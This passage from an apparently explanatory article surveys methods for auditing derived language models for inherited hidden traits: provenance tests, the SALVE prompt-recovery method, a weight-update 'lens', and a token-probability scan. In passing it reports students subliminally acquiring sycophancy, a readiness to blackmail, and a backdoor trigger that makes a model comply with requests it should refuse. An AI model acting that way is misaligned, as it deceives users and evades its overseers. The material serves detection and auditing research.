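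Simple comparisons of weights fail almost completely to identify related models after pruning, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which compares the models' computations instead. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a set of likely relatives at a chosen level of confidence. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses patterns in the weights to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

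### Testing descent from outputs

Many models are available only through an online service that keeps their weights private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only prompts to test whether one model derives from another. They choose random short texts with no obvious continuation and count how often the suspected parent and child produce the same next token. They also compare the child with control models that are not its ancestors, to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance.

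Suppose a model agrees with Fern on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. If $m$ is the average of the two rates and $T$ is the number of prompts, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.48}{\sqrt{2m(1-m)/T}} \approx 6.3.$$

A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries. The suspected parent has to beat every control after a correction for multiple tests.

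Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the parent-child pairs the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real pairs. It can miss a child after heavy fine-tuning, and it can mistake two models with similar training data for relatives. It might also identify a student that closely imitates its teacher as a relative. That mistake would be useful in an audit of traits, but the result wouldn't show whether the student had inherited the teacher's weights or only learned from its answers.

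### Descent without the trait

These tests detect descent so well partly because they rely on features that have little to do with a model's behaviour. A model can keep the order of its hidden units long after losing the trait that an auditor cares about. For example, CodeLlama's weights show beyond reasonable doubt that it descends from Llama 2, yet Zhu and colleagues found that its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

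A positive result from an output test is closer to evidence about behaviour, but it covers only random short prompts, so a readiness to blackmail would hardly affect the score. A finding that one model does not descend from another does not rule out a shared trait, because Tang and Yen's student models acquired a teacher's attitude to harm without any of its weights.

An auditor who has shown that two models are related therefore still has to look for the trait. If the auditor knows what to look for, the simplest way is to test the model's behaviour directly. Several recent methods are designed to identify a trait that nobody has named in advance.

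### Recovering a trait from training data

The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, called SALVE, looks for a system prompt that would explain the data. Suppose a teacher with the system prompt $s^*$ answered some requests $x$. With a candidate prompt $s$, the original model's average loss on those answers is

$$\text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big].$$

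The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $s$ is the teacher's real prompt. In theory, then, the prompt that predicts the data best is the one that produced it. Nobody can try every possible text, so SALVE takes a detour:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and trains them to predict the data while the model stays frozen.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the vectors into words.
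3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, sampling many continuations and keeping those that predict the data best.

In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal from number lists written by Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method of the same type did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods never named the right animal.

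SALVE also recovered the teacher's preferred animal from data that had barely changed the students. Two Llama students hardly picked up their teachers' preferences, but both acquired them once the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt in training and testing. So a student's lack of a trait is weak evidence that its training data is clean, because the trait may appear if another developer uses the same data with different settings.

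The method was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a system prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a more generic one that fitted the data better. The method worked well on existing preference data that another model had selected to promote sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could guess the trait, while the auditor could almost never guess it from prompts produced from randomly chosen data. Some of the recovered text was still misleading. For example, one run with Llama on the sycophancy data produced a friendly film recommendation.

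SALVE needs the training data and the weights of a model to run it on. It doesn't need the teacher or a trained student, so the makers of Fern-Sums could use it before training. Someone who downloads Fern-Sums could use it only if the makers published the ten thousand solutions.

### Reading a trait from a weight update

Amjith and colleagues need no training data. Their weight lens starts from $\Delta W_m$, the change that training made to each matrix $m$ that writes into the residual stream. For every candidate word $w$, they find the direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents the word in the base model, and compute

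$$s(w) = \sum_m \big\|\hat\tau_w^T\,\Delta W_m\big\|^2.$$

A word's score is high if the update tends to write along that word's direction. A rank-1 update to a single matrix writes only along one line, so the highest-scoring word is the one whose direction is closest to that line.

The test covered 30 students, each trained on 100,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured one of three animals or three colours. The lens ranked the right word first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a related word came first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. On a shorter list of 30 animals or colours, the lens ranked the trait first for 25 students, while a ranking based on the students' own answers did so for at most 17.

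Some word always ranks first, even for a student without a trait, so the researchers compared each score with scores from ten students of a neutral teacher. In their sample, this comparison perfectly separated students with a trait from those without one.

The lens did worse when the teacher's trait was hatred of something. It did not rank the hated thing among its top ten words for any of the 19 students of such teachers, and it ranked words such as "coward" and "stressful" higher. A modified version ranked "disgusting" first for all 19. After removing that word's direction, it continued one word at a time and reached the hated thing within 20 words for 10 of the 19 students.

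An auditor needs the weights of both the student and its base to use the lens, so it makes sense to run the descent tests first. The difference between a merged model and its base combines several updates, and the difference between a 4-bit copy and its base includes rounding error. It is not yet known whether the lens can still reveal a trait in those cases.

### From number lists to pictures

Amjith and colleagues trained their student models from Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image. When a cat student processed the prompt "My favorite animal.", the generator drew cats 5.7 percentage points more often. With a leopard student and the prompt "A spotted animal.", the share of leopards rose by 9.4 points.

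The effect inside the students was broader than the pictures suggest. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images moved toward the trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between images of the trait and images of similar things.

In the pictures, colours rose by only 0.6 points on average. The colour of "a dress" depends mainly on how the encoder represents the word "dress", while the student shifts every word by a similar amount. A tester who looked only at pictures would have found nothing wrong with the 15 colour students, but the weight lens ranked the right colour first for 14 of them.

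The experiments also show that a finding about a teacher can mislead us about its students. Students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model, so the subject had passed to them without the hatred. The teacher's attitude did matter for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour 65% of the time when the teacher loved it but only 3% when the teacher hated it.

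The generator's other weights had not changed, and a family tree of image generators would show no new ancestor. A complete record also has to list a system's component models.

### Limits set by where the signal sits

Madl compares a preference for a single token with a more complex behaviour, and shows that the right way to look for a trait depends on which part of the network carries it. In the single-token experiments, a Pythia-410M student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token except the teacher's favourite, such as "seven". The student still became about 50% likely to produce that token, up from under 0.01%. Leaving out the 100 most closely related tokens as well, such as "eight" and "nine", reduced this to 3%.

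This kind of preference passed just as strongly to RedPajama-3B, which uses the same tokens as Pythia but was pretrained separately. An auditor who cleared RedPajama because it does not descend from Pythia would have been wrong.

Such a trait can be detected in the finished student. Madl compared each student's token probabilities on neutral prompts with those of control students that had no trait, and flagged the token with the most unusual rise in probability. Between a student with a trait and one without, this scan scored the one with the trait higher more than 99% of the time, in both Pythia and Qwen. The scan requires the student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary and a set of control students, but not access to the teacher.

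The same scan failed for sycophancy. Madl trained a Gemma-3-1B teacher to agree with users' claims, and measured the effect as the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase with true ones. The student was trained on the teacher's probabilities with words such as "yes" and "right" left out, but it still acquired 63% of the effect. Leaving out related words as well hardly changed the result. The sycophancy remained when Madl combined the student's inner layers with the original model's output matrix, while the reverse combination had almost none.

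The scan flagged unusual tokens in the sycophantic student, but no single token expressed the behaviour, and editing the flagged tokens did not remove it. The training prompts contained users' claims, so the sycophancy did not pass through unrelated data. A direct test for sycophancy, which Madl used, also finds it easily. The serious gap is behaviour that nobody thinks to test for. In a further experiment, students inherited a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, a secret trigger that made the model comply with requests it should refuse. The scan picked up a side effect but not the trigger, and attempts to provoke the behaviour without the trigger failed.

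### The Fern family, step by step

Suppose auditors have tested Fern thoroughly, found its reckless advice in long conversations, and recorded how often it names owls.

**Fern-Owl** is Fern with some additional fine-tuning. Its makers should repeat the long-conversation test, because the fine-tuning probably didn't affect the long-conversation fault but may have. They also need to test for new traits, such as the liking for owls, which didn't exist when Fern was audited.

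**Fern-Sums** could have inherited traits from two models, so it needs checks for both. The long-conversation test covers Fern, whose weights it started from. To check for traits from its teacher, Fern-Owl, the makers should test Fern-Sums for every trait on record for Fern-Owl and compare the results with those of a control student trained on plain Fern's solutions to the same problems. A descent test would show that Fern-Sums and Fern-Owl are related, since both come from Fern, but not that one taught the other. If nobody recorded the teacher, an outsider could still apply the weight lens to the difference between Fern-Sums and Fern. If the student had started from a different base, the makers would need that base's audit instead of Fern's, and they should look especially for broad habits such as a readiness to play roles.

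Fern-Mix needs the long-conversation test too. Its makers should also repeat the owl preference, arithmetic and refusal measurements on it, because the parents' results don't establish what Fern-Mix's will be.

The behavioural tests need repeating on Fern-Mix-4bit in the exact format people will run, especially for anything a developer had trained away. Any detector that reads internal values needs to be checked against the model's behaviour again. Another 4-bit version made with a different method needs its own tests.
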